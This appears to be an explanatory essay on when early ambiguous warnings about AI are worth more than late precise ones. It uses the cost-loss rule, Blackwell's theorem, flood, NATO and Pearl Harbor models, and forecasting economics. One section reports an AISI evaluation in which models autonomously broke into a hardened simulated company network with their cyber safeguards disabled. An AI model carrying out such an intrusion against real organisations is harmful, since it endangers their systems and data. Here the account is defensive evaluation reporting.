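# Early ambiguous warning and late precise warning about AI: when each is worth more

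## What the two kinds of warning are and how a warning gets its value

A warning is a signal that raises the probability a decision-maker gives to a future harmful event. Warnings about advanced AI differ in how early they come and how precise they are, and earlier warnings tend to be less precise. An early ambiguous warning comes long before the event but leaves open whether, when or in what form it will happen. A late precise warning leaves little doubt about the event but comes shortly before it. Comparing their value takes some decision theory, most of which meteorologists, statisticians and economists worked out long before anyone applied it to AI.

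### A forecast and a test result

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Before this update, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

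Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that AI progress at the company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They acknowledged that they had published in a hurry and that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Their dates have moved considerably before. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an easier milestone, the automation of software engineering, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

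A warning of the other kind came three weeks after the November forecast. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must attack on its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

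Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak route left by AISI for models to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models began with a connection to the network but no login credentials. Their only objective was to recover the stored, scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research domain, and they had to choose their own method. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

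AISI listed the test's limits at length. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The machines had automated protection, but no security team was watching. The network was small and had no cloud systems or real users, and a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. But a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve on these results, which AISI calls "a floor, not a ceiling".

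Both warnings, then, are ambiguous somewhere, and it helps to separate four kinds of ambiguity.

| Open question | AI Futures Project forecast, November 2026 | AISI result, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | "Likely", unless someone deliberately slows development | Settled for the test network; open for a real company with active defenders |
| When | Central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method | The capability exists now; the date of a serious attack with it is open |
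| What form | A capability, from which several dangers could follow, among them misaligned AI improving itself and theft of the technology by China | Intrusion into a company network; attacker and target are open |
| How bad | Open over a very wide range | Open; the test stopped at one password and did not measure damage |

The label "late precise warning" fits the right-hand column only loosely, because a warning's precision depends on which event it is meant to warn of. An AI model can already break into a hardened network unaided, so the AISI result is not a warning of that event. It is a warning that criminals could use such a model against a real company, but whether and when they will is unknown, and the lead time may be short.

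Lead time also differs between recipients. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its cyber range between 10 and 13 November, before the model was public (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI launched the model within days. The companies whose networks an attacker might target read about the result on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch.

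### How a warning changes a probability

Two rates describe how well a warning system separates real dangers from imagined ones. The hit rate is the share of events that the system warns of beforehand. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without an event in which the system warns anyway. Neither rate measures lead time, the time between a warning and the event, so a system can score very well on both and still warn too late for anyone to use the warning.

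Suppose a decision-maker thinks that a harmful event has a probability of 0.2, and that the available warning system has a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3. In 100 such cases the event comes 20 times, and the system raises the alarm in 14 of those. In the other 80 cases nothing happens, but the system raises the alarm in 24 of them. That makes 38 alarms, of which 14 are real. Bayes' rule is the same count written in probabilities:

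P(event | alarm) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

The absence of an alarm also changes the probability of the event, lowering it from 0.2 to about 0.10, because the event occurs in 6 of the 62 cases without an alarm.

An alarm from this system nearly doubles the probability, yet 24 of the 38 alarms, or 63%, are false. This share differs from the false-alarm rate of 30% because it depends on how rare the event is as well as on the quality of the system. A system can therefore be worth listening to even if most of its warnings were false. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here about 2.3, measures the strength of an alarm. A much sharper system, with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, has a ratio of 47.5, and its alarm would raise the same starting probability to 0.92.

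For a frost or a missile launch, people can estimate such rates from a record. There is no record of past arrivals of superhuman AI researchers, so any hit rate for a forecast of one is a judgement. Lifland and colleagues show how updating can work without a record. They used their forecasting model to produce many possible trajectories of AI progress, then kept only those that matched METR's estimate for November 2026. This applies Bayes' rule by elimination. The remaining trajectories had a median arrival date of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the two points together imply slower growth than the November figure alone.

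This approach has a weakness. The paper reports that even the most aggressive version of its model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. The filter therefore keeps only a thin tail of trajectories, and a surprise that large is also some evidence that the model itself is wrong. A search for the fault reached no firm conclusion. The paper's simpler extrapolations, which mostly land between July 2027 and mid-2028, offer some support. But two of those use the same self-reported figures on how much AI helps with the work, and a third extends a chart from Anthropic, the company that METR's estimate is about. Signals that share inputs can all be wrong together, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among independent signals would.

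### When a changed probability is worth something

The value of information is how much better someone can expect to do by deciding with a signal than by making the best decision without it. A signal therefore has value only if it can change an action. Someone who would do the same thing after an alarm as after silence gains nothing from a warning system, however accurate it is.

Weather economics has a simple rule for the point at which a probability should change an action, known as the cost-loss rule. Consider a fruit grower who can protect an orchard against frost tonight for $25,000, and who will lose $100,000 of fruit if frost strikes bare trees. Protection costs $25,000 for certain. Doing nothing costs, on average, the probability of frost times $100,000. Protection is the cheaper choice once the probability exceeds 25,000 / 100,000, or 0.25. In general:

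act when p > C / L

where p is the probability of the event, C the cost of protection and L the loss that protection prevents.

The probability of frost is again 0.2, below the 0.25 threshold for protecting the trees, so without a warning system the grower does nothing and expects to lose $20,000 a night. With the weaker of the two systems above, the grower protects the trees after an alarm, when the probability of frost is 0.37, and does nothing otherwise, when it is 0.10. The average cost is $9,500 for protection (0.38 × $25,000) plus $6,000 for frosts that come without an alarm (0.06 × $100,000), or $15,500 in total. The system is therefore worth $4,500 a night, even though nearly two-thirds of its alarms are false.

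The same system is worth nothing to some other growers. A grower whose protection costs $50,000 has a threshold of 0.5, which the probability after an alarm never reaches. Another who can protect the trees for $5,000 has a threshold of 0.05 and will protect them even when there is no alarm. Only growers whose ratio of cost to loss is between about 0.10 and 0.37 can use the system, whereas the sharper one is useful for ratios between about 0.01 and 0.92. An ambiguous warning can still be useful, but it can change a narrower range of decisions, and expensive protections are among the first to fall outside that range as ambiguity increases.

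Two people may agree that the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 0.4 and still disagree about what to do, because one has in mind a measure that costs a hundredth of the loss and the other a measure that costs half of it. People who seem to disagree about the evidence for an AI forecast may therefore be disagreeing about C and L.

The value of the AISI result also depends on whether it changes what each organisation does. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of these models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", but it need not change every organisation's decisions. A firm already rebuilding its defences at full speed learns little it can use, while one that had relied on expert attacks being too expensive to waste on it has good reason to reconsider,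 given a median cost of $168. The effect on OpenAI is harder to judge. Thesis9 reports that the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for users who want broader access. But OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its own risk scale, and might have taken these steps without AISI's test. If so, the test was worth little to OpenAI as a warning, though it may have been worth a great deal to others as confirmation.

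The four kinds of ambiguity relate to the rule in different ways. Doubt about whether the event will come is doubt about p, and doubt about how bad it will be is doubt about L. Doubt about form is harder to fit in, because protection against the wrong form of the event costs C and prevents no loss. Doubt about when the event will come has no place in the rule, because the grower is deciding only about tonight.

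The rule makes two further assumptions that hold well for orchards but badly for AI. The first is that people can agree on L. If L includes human extinction, the ratio C / L shrinks towards zero and almost any warning seems to justify almost any measure, so the rule no longer helps anyone decide. One sensible reply is to make C include everything a drastic measure puts at risk, such as medical advances forgone or power concentrated in the hands of whoever enforces it, but then C is as contested as L. The second assumption is that there is only one decision-maker, who can always ignore a free signal and so can never expect to lose by receiving it. Warnings about AI also reach rivals. A forecast that superhuman AI researchers will arrive next year might persuade a regulator to prepare and a competing company to speed up, and the combined effect could be worse than if there had been no forecast.

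### Why better evidence does not always make a better warning

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed exactly when warnings can be ranked by quality alone, without considering any particular person's costs and losses. One signal is more informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, if someone who has the first could imitate the second by adding random noise. He proved that this condition holds exactly when every decision-maker does at least as well with the first signal as with the second, whatever their prior probability, options and stakes.

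The two systems above meet the condition. Someone who receives the sharp signal can pass on a random 72% of its alarms and raise an alarm in a random 29% of the cases where it gives none. The output then has a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, the same as the weaker system. So nobody facing a given decision should prefer the weaker system.

Many pairs of signals have no such order, and which is better depends on who is using them. Suppose a cautious system catches 60% of events with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a jumpy one catches 99% with a false-alarm rate of 40%. Adding noise to one cannot reproduce the other. With a prior of 0.2, an alarm from the cautious system raises the probability to 0.94, while an alarm from the jumpy one raises it to only 0.38. For a decision-maker with a threshold of 0.5, only the cautious system is useful, because the jumpy one's alarms never reach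 the threshold. For a decision-maker with a threshold of 0.05, only the jumpy system is useful, because its silence lowers the probability to about 0.004, while silence from the cautious one still leaves it at 0.09, too high to relax.

Blackwell's theorem compares signals for people who choose from the same set of actions. A later warning usually leaves fewer actions, because some protections take longer to get working after a warning (the response time) than the time that remains (the lead time). The theorem then doesn't apply, and a late warning can be worth less than an early one even if it is the better signal in Blackwell's sense.

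Suppose the orchard's weak warning comes in the afternoon, when $25,000 still buys full protection, and the sharp one comes at midnight, when the same money saves only 30% of the crop. The grower should still act on the midnight warning, since a probability of 0.92 exceeds 25,000 / 30,000, or 0.83. But the average cost is now $19,450, compared with $20,000 without any warning, so the midnight warning is worth only $550, while the afternoon one is worth $4,500. The two would be worth the same if protection at midnight saved about 51% of the crop. Above that share the late precise warning is worth more, and below it the early ambiguous one is, even though the accuracy of both warnings stays the same.

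### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same problem as the grower, but with less reliable numbers and no later forecast of known accuracy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". It says that acting on limited evidence might lead institutions to adopt "ineffective or even harmful policies", while waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society vulnerable to risks" (quoted by the news site Machine Herald, 2026).

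A government that acts early risks more than the grower, who might waste $25,000. If the warning leaves open what form the danger will take, the government may write rules for the wrong danger. Those rules would cost money, prevent nothing, and perhaps do damage of their own. If the government waits, p grows more accurate as evidence comes in, but L, the loss that protection can still prevent, may shrink. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the dilemma alone does not imply one. Which choice is worse depends on how fast the evidence improves compared with how fast the preventable loss shrinks, which can differ between risks.

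Stronger evidence about AI also takes time to produce. In April 2026 a model first completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small and weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a new range, Zero Energy. Both Astra models beat it the first time AISI used it. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". A policymaker who decided in April to wait for proof that a model could break into a hardened network would have had it in less than eight months, but by then GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for about two weeks.

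## Response time and what can still be done when the warning comes

The grower's midnight warning was accurate, but by then frost protection could save only 30% of the crop. Dangers that take years to prepare for pose the same problem on a larger scale. The cost-loss rule can compare an early signal with a late one once it includes the share of the loss that a response can still prevent.

### What a signal is worth to someone who acts on it

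Suppose a government fears an AI-assisted attack on its electricity grid. It puts the probability of an attack at 0.2 and the loss from one at 100 units. It could replace the grid's vulnerable control software, which would take three years, cost 20 units and prevent 80% of the loss. Or it could disconnect the most exposed equipment, which would take a few months, cost 10 units and prevent 20%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison.

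Without a warning, neither programme is worth its cost. The three-year programme reduces the expected loss by 16 (0.2 × 80) but costs 20. The crash programme reduces it by 4 but costs 10. The government therefore does nothing and faces an expected loss of 20.

If the government has a warning signal and acts whenever there is an alarm, the signal is worth

V = p·h·e·L − [p·h + (1 − p)·f]·c

where p is the prior probability of the event, h the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate, L the loss, e the share of the loss that the response prevents, and c the cost of the response. The first term is the average loss prevented, which comes only from attacks that the signal catches. The square bracket is the probability of an alarm, true or false, because the government pays for the response either way. If V is negative, the government should ignore the alarms, and the signal is worth nothing.

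Lead time, which has no symbol of its own in the formula, mainly affects e, because a government with less time can put less protection in place.

Now give the government one of two signals. The early one comes four years before the attack and has the same rates as the orchard's weak system, a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3. The late one comes six months before the attack, with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. After the early signal there is time for the three-year programme, but after the late signal there is time only for the crash programme. In 100 such cases, 20 of which end in an attack, the results are:

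| Signal and response | Attacks met with a response | Times the government pays | Loss prevented | Total cost | Average value per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal, three-year programme every time | 20 | 100 | 1,600 | 2,000 | −4.0 |
| No signal, crash programme every time | 20 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | −6.0 |
| Early signal, three-year programme | 14 | 38 | 1,120 | 760 | 3.6 |
| Late signal, crash programme | 19 | 23 | 380 | 230 | 1.5 |
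| Late signal, three-year programme, if there were time | 19 | 23 | 1,520 | 460 | 10.6 |

The early signal is worth more than twice as much as the late one, even though it misses six attacks rather than one and raises 24 false alarms rather than four. This is because the late signal doesn't leave the government enough time to finish the three-year programme. If it did, the late signal would be worth 10.6 (last row), about 9 more than it is worth now.

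More accuracy can't make up for this. Even a perfect late signal, with no misses and no false alarms, would be worth only 2.0, because the crash programme saves a net 10 in each of the 20 attacks. But if the programme prevented more than about 31% of the loss instead of 20%, at the same cost, the late signal would be worth more than the early one.

Which signal is worth more also depends on the prior probability of an attack. At a prior of 0.1, so many early alarms are false that acting on them loses money on average, while the late signal is still worth 0.5. The two signals are worth the same at a prior of about 0.14. At a prior of 0.3, starting the three-year programme without any warning gains 4 on average, while waiting for the late signal would gain only 2.5, so the late signal is worth nothing. The early signal still has some value, because the government can avoid an unnecessary programme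 if no early alarm comes. Above a prior of about 0.44, the government should start building without waiting for either signal.

In *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, Paté-Cornell (1986) presented a method for weighing the rate of false alerts against lead time. Flood researchers have since made the same kind of calculation with real numbers.

### How protection grows with lead time

Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, studied the White Cart Water, a small, fast-rising river that floods parts of southern Glasgow. Like the formula above, their calculation multiplies hits by the loss that a response avoids, then subtracts the cost of responding to both hits and false alarms. They first assumed perfect forecasts, to isolate the value of warning time. One hour's warning reduced expected annual damage by 2%, three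 hours by only 3%, four hours by 9%, and five or six hours by 11%.

The benefit rises in jumps because each extra stretch of time lets households save another category of belongings. It stays low because they don't have time to protect the buildings. A flood warning a few hours earlier is therefore worth a lot at some points on the curve and nothing at others.

With imperfect forecasts, five hours' warning was best for anyone whose response cost less than about 80% of the loss it avoided. People with a more expensive response did better with one hour's warning, which produced no false alarms in the test period. Six hours was worse than five because the forecasts were less accurate and residents could save nothing more in the extra hour. The test covered nearly eleven years but only about a dozen floods, and the three-hour forecasts happened to do worse than the five-hour ones, so the ranking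 of similar warning times is shaky. The finding that the benefit levels off after five hours is more reliable, because it depends on what people can carry out of a house rather than on a few forecasts.

*Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* (Bischiniotis, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2019) works through an idealised case in which build time has a more direct effect. It combines real forecasts for a stretch of the Victoria Nile in Uganda with an imaginary settlement that workers protect with a ring of sandbags. A complete ring takes about four days for a small flood and seven for a medium one, which needs a higher wall. The forecasts were worth most at roughly those lead times. Shorter warning left gaps in the ring. Longer warning could not improve a ring that was already complete, and the forecasts generally missed more floods. For big floods, warning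 beyond eight days brought no extra protection because the budget covered only 30% of the area.

Longer lead time is therefore useful only until there is enough to complete the best affordable response. For the government with the three-year programme, a warning ten years ahead would be no better than one four years ahead, unless the extra time allowed a slower but more effective response, such as rebuilding the grid to a safer design. If the ten-year warning were also less accurate, it would be worse.

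In both flood studies, the late forecasts were generally more accurate than the early ones. But the intelligence analyst Grabo, in *Strategic Warning*, rejects the common belief that evidence of an attack becomes clearer as the attack approaches. The most visible preparations are large movements of troops and supplies, which often begin weeks or months ahead. The last steps, such as staff conferences and final orders, involve little that an outsider can observe, and there may even be an apparent lull. If the late signal in the grid example were no more accurate than the early one, acting on it would lose 1.0 on average, so the signal would be worth nothing. The case for waiting therefore depends on the evidence improving, which is less certain when someone has a reason to hide it.

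### Decision time and build time

Response time consists of decision time, from the warning to the decision to act, and build time, from that decision to working protection. Verkade and Werner draw the same distinction when they separate a forecast's lead time from the "mitigation time" left to residents, but they treat the difference as negligible, as do Bischiniotis and colleagues. That is reasonable where a forecast above an agreed threshold automatically starts the response, but few governments handle expensive, contested measures that way.

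In the grid example, the early signal comes four years ahead and building takes three, so the government can take a year to decide without losing any protection. A longer delay soon erases the early signal's advantage. Suppose protection grows steadily during the three years of building, and the government pays the full cost even if the attack interrupts the work. If the decision takes about 19 months, the programme prevents only 65% of the loss, and the early signal is worth no more than the late one. If it takes two years, the programme prevents 53%, and acting on the early signal is no longer worth the cost.

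Ambiguity can lengthen decision time. People who doubt a warning tend to ask for more evidence before they commit resources to a response, so they may use up part of an early warning's extra lead time waiting for a better warning. How much they use up depends on who decides, and a Cold War study tried to estimate it for an alliance.

### How long NATO would have taken to mobilise

In *The Timeliness of a NATO Response to an Impending Warsaw Pact Attack* (1975), written for an agency of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Brown, Kelly and colleagues tried to predict the day on which NATO would begin to mobilise. They considered a single scenario, in which the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact mobilises for 30 days and then attacks, whatever NATO does.

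They divided the delay between NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who had to recommend mobilisation, and the North Atlantic Council, in which the member states had to approve it. They built a formal model of the commander's part of the delay. Six experienced intelligence analysts worked through a script of daily reports and estimated the probability of an attack. The estimated probability rose from 19% on the day the Pact began to mobilise (day 0) to 53% on day 7 and 98% on the eve of the attack.

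People with command and intelligence experience rated the outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1,000. They gave 0 to a surprise attack on an unprepared NATO, 100 to an attack on a fully mobilised NATO, 995 to mobilising against an attack that never came, and 1,000 to continued peace. A false alarm therefore lowered the score by 5 points, one-twentieth of the 100 points that full mobilisation added if an attack came.

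On day 0, waiting scored higher in the model than mobilising, even though the probability of an attack was 19% and a false alarm would do little harm. This was because the alternative to mobilising that day was mobilising later. If an attack was coming, mobilising at once scored 89.9, and mobilising about a week later, as a defence specialist predicted NATO would, scored 77.6, so the delay put about 12 points at risk. At a probability of 19%, mobilising immediately gained an average of 2.3 points by avoiding that risk and lost an average of 3.8 to possible false alarms. Day 7 was the first day on which mobilising scored higher, by only about a tenth of a point.

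Brown and colleagues therefore estimated that the commander's lag would be about seven days and that the council would add roughly eight more, leaving NATO 15 fewer days to mobilise than the Pact. After allowing for uncertainty about the intelligence, they expected NATO to have between 9 and 21 days.

The analysts estimated the council's lag by informal military judgement, not with the model, because they did not expect the council to behave like one rational decision-maker. Its members were sovereign states. Higher alert levels would disrupt rail and barge traffic and affect fuel reserves, and less stable governments might have more reservations about military action. Full mobilisation would also be difficult to reverse unless the Pact made some concessions. The analysts also expected the commander to draw better conclusions than the council from poor or ambiguous intelligence. In their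 timeline, the council approves mobilisation at about the time reports arrive that Soviet divisions are moving into forward positions. By waiting for this precise warning instead of acting on the earlier ambiguous one, the council loses about eight days of preparation.

The commander's seven-day wait depends heavily on the loss assigned to a false alarm. If that loss had been 2.5 points instead of 5, with all other inputs unchanged, mobilising would have been the better choice on day 0. If it had been 10 points, waiting would still have been better on day 7. Brown and colleagues call the forecasts "critically sensitive" to this judgement and admit that it is controversial. A commander might believe that one or two false alarms would destroy NATO politically, or that they would do almost no harm. If NATO mobilised and no attack came, people might even credit it with preventing one.

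All of this is a prediction of how people would behave in a crisis that never happened. Military experts who estimated the commander's lag directly put it between three and nine days, which fits the model's seven. But people with similar backgrounds supplied the model's inputs, so the agreement supports the model only modestly. The fixed scenario probably exaggerates the delay, because a commander who hoped to deter the Pact might recommend mobilisation three or four days earlier. The commander could also order some military measures without the council, which would leave NATO better prepared than a 15-day lag suggests.

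The 15 remaining days would have been just enough under US plans, which allowed ten days to bring reinforcements to Europe and up to five more for them to become ready to fight (Ball, *Strategic Warning Time*, 1993). But planners commonly assumed that the Pact could prepare a limited attack in about four days, a more ambitious one in nine and a campaign against all of Western Europe in 14. A 15-day decision would have taken longer than any of these preparations. The council might have decided faster if the evidence had built up faster, but it could hardly have left 15 days for reinforcement.

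The United States dealt with this by shortening build time. Ball reports that during the 1980s the country kept nearly six divisions' worth of troops and 27 fighter squadrons in Europe, and stored equipment there for units that would fly in later. Planners expected ambiguous indications and some delay in acting on them, so they paid in advance for forces that needed less warning. Build time may be the only part of response time that a defender can shorten if it cannot make allies decide faster.

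### Pearl Harbor and the last useful moment

In the NATO model, each day of delay reduces readiness, some days more than others. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, instead consider a response that is either in time or too late. Their example is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. They imagine a US Navy analyst who starts work on 27 November and must decide each half-day whether to issue an alert or wait for more evidence.

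The analyst does not know where Japan's aircraft carriers are, where they are going or how urgent their orders are. The main evidence is radio silence, which in reality US naval intelligence took to mean that the carriers were still in home waters. In the model, silence is more likely in some parts of the Pacific than in others, so each further half-day of silence shifts the probabilities a little. The analyst then projects the carriers' movements and estimates when they could come within range of each of six possible targets.

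Each target has a minimum lead time, which is the least warning the planned response needs to work. It is two days for Oahu and seven days for Singapore and Borneo. An alert avoids the whole loss that an unwarned attack would cause if it meets this minimum, and none of it otherwise.

With these inputs, the best date for an Oahu alert is 2 December, five days before the real attack. Warning earlier than the minimum lead time has no benefit in this model, because the response is already as complete as it can be. It is even slightly harmful, because the model discounts future costs by 1.5% a day, which favors a later alert. Blum and Paté-Cornell based that rate on the military chiefs' wish to postpone war while reinforcements were on their way to the Philippines. They also assume that the crisis will come sooner or later, so an alert can be premature but never false. This is a large simplification,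 since most of the early alarms in the grid example are false.

The alert resulted from the model's assumed stakes, and the evidence contributed little. The model's starting assumptions gave Manila Bay a probability of more than 85% as the carriers' target and Oahu less than 10%. On 2 December the probability of an imminent attack on Oahu was too small to show on the paper's chart. But the model sets the loss from an attack on Oahu without timely warning at 1 and the loss from an alert at 0.00001, so by the cost-loss rule a probability of one in 100,000 would justify an alert.

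Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how US leaders had weighed these costs, and they say only "the authors' sense of history" justifies their figures for costs and lead times. Near the values they chose, the result was more sensitive to the cost of an unwarned attack than to the cost of an alert or the minimum lead time. The model is therefore poor evidence that better analysis would have saved the fleet, but better evidence that a warning of the most likely attack can distract from a less likely and much worse one.

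The two military models lead to different advice partly because the harm from a false alarm is set at a twentieth of the value of full readiness in one and a hundred-thousandth of the loss in the other. They also differ in their assumptions about time. If protection builds up gradually, as in mobilisation, acting sooner always has some advantage. But a decision-maker can wait until the last useful moment without losing anything if the response takes a fixed time and then works completely, as with sending ships to sea.

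To use that freedom, the decision-maker must know roughly when the last useful moment to act is, and an early ambiguous warning often leaves this unclear. Grabo cites a study of 162 military operations with a planned date, of which about 44% started late, 5% started early and only 51% started on time. Delays mostly give the defender more time than expected. AI forecasts have recently erred in the other direction, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier at least twice in 2026. A government that relied on the older dates and spent its spare year deliberating might have found that it no longer had three years left to build.

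## Whether sharper short-range forecasts can replace early ones

A government that needs three years to build protection, as in the grid example, has good reason to want warnings four years ahead, but such warnings are vague and hard to improve. The government could instead fund sharper short-range forecasts and adjust its plans as each one arrives. For AI, that would mean more tests of existing models, like AISI's cyber ranges, and fewer forecasts of what models might do in several years.

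The economists Millner and Heyen make the strongest formal argument for this alternative. In *Prediction* (2021), and earlier in a 2018 working paper with the same title, they object to the common inference that we need better long-run forecasts because the long run is very uncertain. They call this a "logical fallacy", since people who can adjust later will have better forecasts by then. They also retell a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. Some of Arrow's colleagues learned that their month-ahead forecasts were no better than chance and asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

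### A model of chasing a moving target

In Millner and Heyen's model, a decision-maker chooses a number in every period, such as a firm's output, the level of a tax or an amount of protection. The best number, called the target, moves over time, and nobody knows exactly where it will go. The decision-maker's loss in each period is half the square of the distance from the target, plus α/2 times the square of the change from the previous period's number, where α is the adjustment cost.

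Because the cost rises with the square of the change, moving four units in one leap costs 16 times as much as moving one unit, while four steps of one unit cost only four times as much. This assumption favours early warning, since someone who learns early that the target will move can save money by starting early and moving in small steps. If the cost were proportional to the size of the change, a leap would cost no more than a series of steps, and short-range forecasts could replace long-range ones completely.

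In the model, the decision-maker receives a new forecast for each future date every period. A period is the interval between forecast updates, such as a day for weather or a quarter for inflation. A forecast's accuracy depends only on its lead time, which is five periods for a date five periods away and four when that date is forecast again next period. Accuracy here means precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the forecast's error. The precisions of successive forecasts for the same date add up, so knowledge about the date accumulates as it approaches.

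Suppose α is 3, so that a change causes three times as much loss as missing the target by the same distance for one period. Millner and Heyen consider this fairly large, because the decision-maker would then follow less than a tenth of the target's variation. Suppose also that the discount factor is 0.95, so a loss next period counts 5% less than the same loss now. The best new number is then a weighted average, with 58% of the weight on the old number and 42% on the expected targets. Each target gets about 45% less weight than the one before it, so all the targets five or more periods away together get only about 2% of the total weight.

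### What a small gain in accuracy is worth

Millner and Heyen first ask what a very small improvement in forecasts m periods ahead is worth, compared with the same improvement one period ahead. In the case where uncertainty keeps growing with distance, the answer is

R_m = β^(m−1) × (1/φ)^(m−1) × [1 − (a²β)^m] / [1 − a²β]

where β is the discount factor, φ describes how quickly uncertainty grows, and a is the weight that the decision-maker puts on the old number (0.58 in the example). This weight depends on α and β:

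a = [1 + α(1 + β) − √((1 + α(1 + β))² − 4α²β)] / (2αβ)

The formula for R_m has three factors. Discounting lowers the value of long-range forecasts because they concern more distant losses. Uncertainty raises their value because a little information helps more where people know less. If φ is 0.9, the variance of the decision-maker's initial beliefs grows by about 5% with each period of distance. Early warning also raises the value of long-range forecasts, because a forecast m periods ahead can improve every adjustment between now and then.

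With α = 3, β = 0.95 and φ = 0.9, the formula gives:

| Periods ahead (m) | Discounting | Uncertainty | Early warning | Relative value (R_m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.52 | 1.46 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 2.58 | 1.46 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 7.40 | 1.46 | 4.1 |

A small gain in accuracy five periods ahead is worth about 1.8 times as much as the same gain one period ahead, and the ratio keeps rising at longer horizons. Early warning contributes little to this further rise because its factor has almost reached its ceiling of about 1.46 by the fifth period. Even an adjustment cost ten times as high would raise that ceiling only to about 3.2. After the fifth period, the ratio rises only because uncertainty grows faster than discounting shrinks the stakes. If φ were 0.98 instead of 0.9, the ratio would peak at about 1.3 three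 periods ahead and then decline.

### Why the answer reverses

A later forecast can provide much of the benefit of an earlier one, but the calculation so far values each gain in accuracy as if no other forecasts existed.

Suppose the decision-maker's uncertainty about some future date has a variance of 1. With no other forecast, an early forecast with a precision of 1 would halve the variance to 0.5. But if a sharper forecast with a precision of 4 arrives just before the date, it reduces the variance to 0.2 on its own, and adding the early forecast lowers it only to 0.17. The early forecast then reduces the variance at the last decision by about 0.03, one-fifteenth of its reduction without the sharper forecast. It still helps with decisions made before the sharper forecast arrives.

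To account for this overlap, Millner and Heyen imagine that the decision-maker has a fixed total of precision to divide among lead times. This is a way to measure value, not a financial budget, because a unit of precision probably costs different amounts at different lead times. In their main case, the total equals the precision of the decision-maker's existing beliefs about the present. Most of it goes to forecasts one to four periods ahead, even when uncertainty grows fast enough for the first calculation to favour the most distant forecasts. Higher adjustment costs shift some precision to longer lead times, but even at very high costs the share beyond ten periods is very small.

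Short-range forecasts are worth more than long-range ones partly because uncertainty about the near future harms decisions most. In the example with α = 3, uncertainty about the target one period ahead does about 30% as much harm as the same uncertainty about the current target, and uncertainty about the target four periods ahead does less than 1% as much. Good one-period forecasts also help with every date as it approaches, and can correct earlier mistakes.

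The reversal depends on forecasts being reasonably informative. When Millner and Heyen cut the total precision to a fiftieth of what the decision-maker already knows about the present, the forecasts are too weak to replace one another, and longer lead times regain much of their share. They call this case unrealistic because beliefs about the future usually come from forecasts. The case is harder to dismiss for AI. If tests and forecasts both add little to what officials already believe, a later signal can't make up for the lack of an earlier one.

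### Earlier warnings on winter roads

The model describes what an ideal decision-maker should want. *The Value of Forecast Improvements* (Anand, 2023) uses road crash records to examine whether real people gain from earlier warnings. Local offices of the US National Weather Service issue winter advisories hours or days before expected snow, ice or blizzards. Anand matched these advisories with police crash reports from 734 counties in 11 states between 2008 and 2018. The data cover about 1.9 million county-days, of which about 92,500 had an active advisory.

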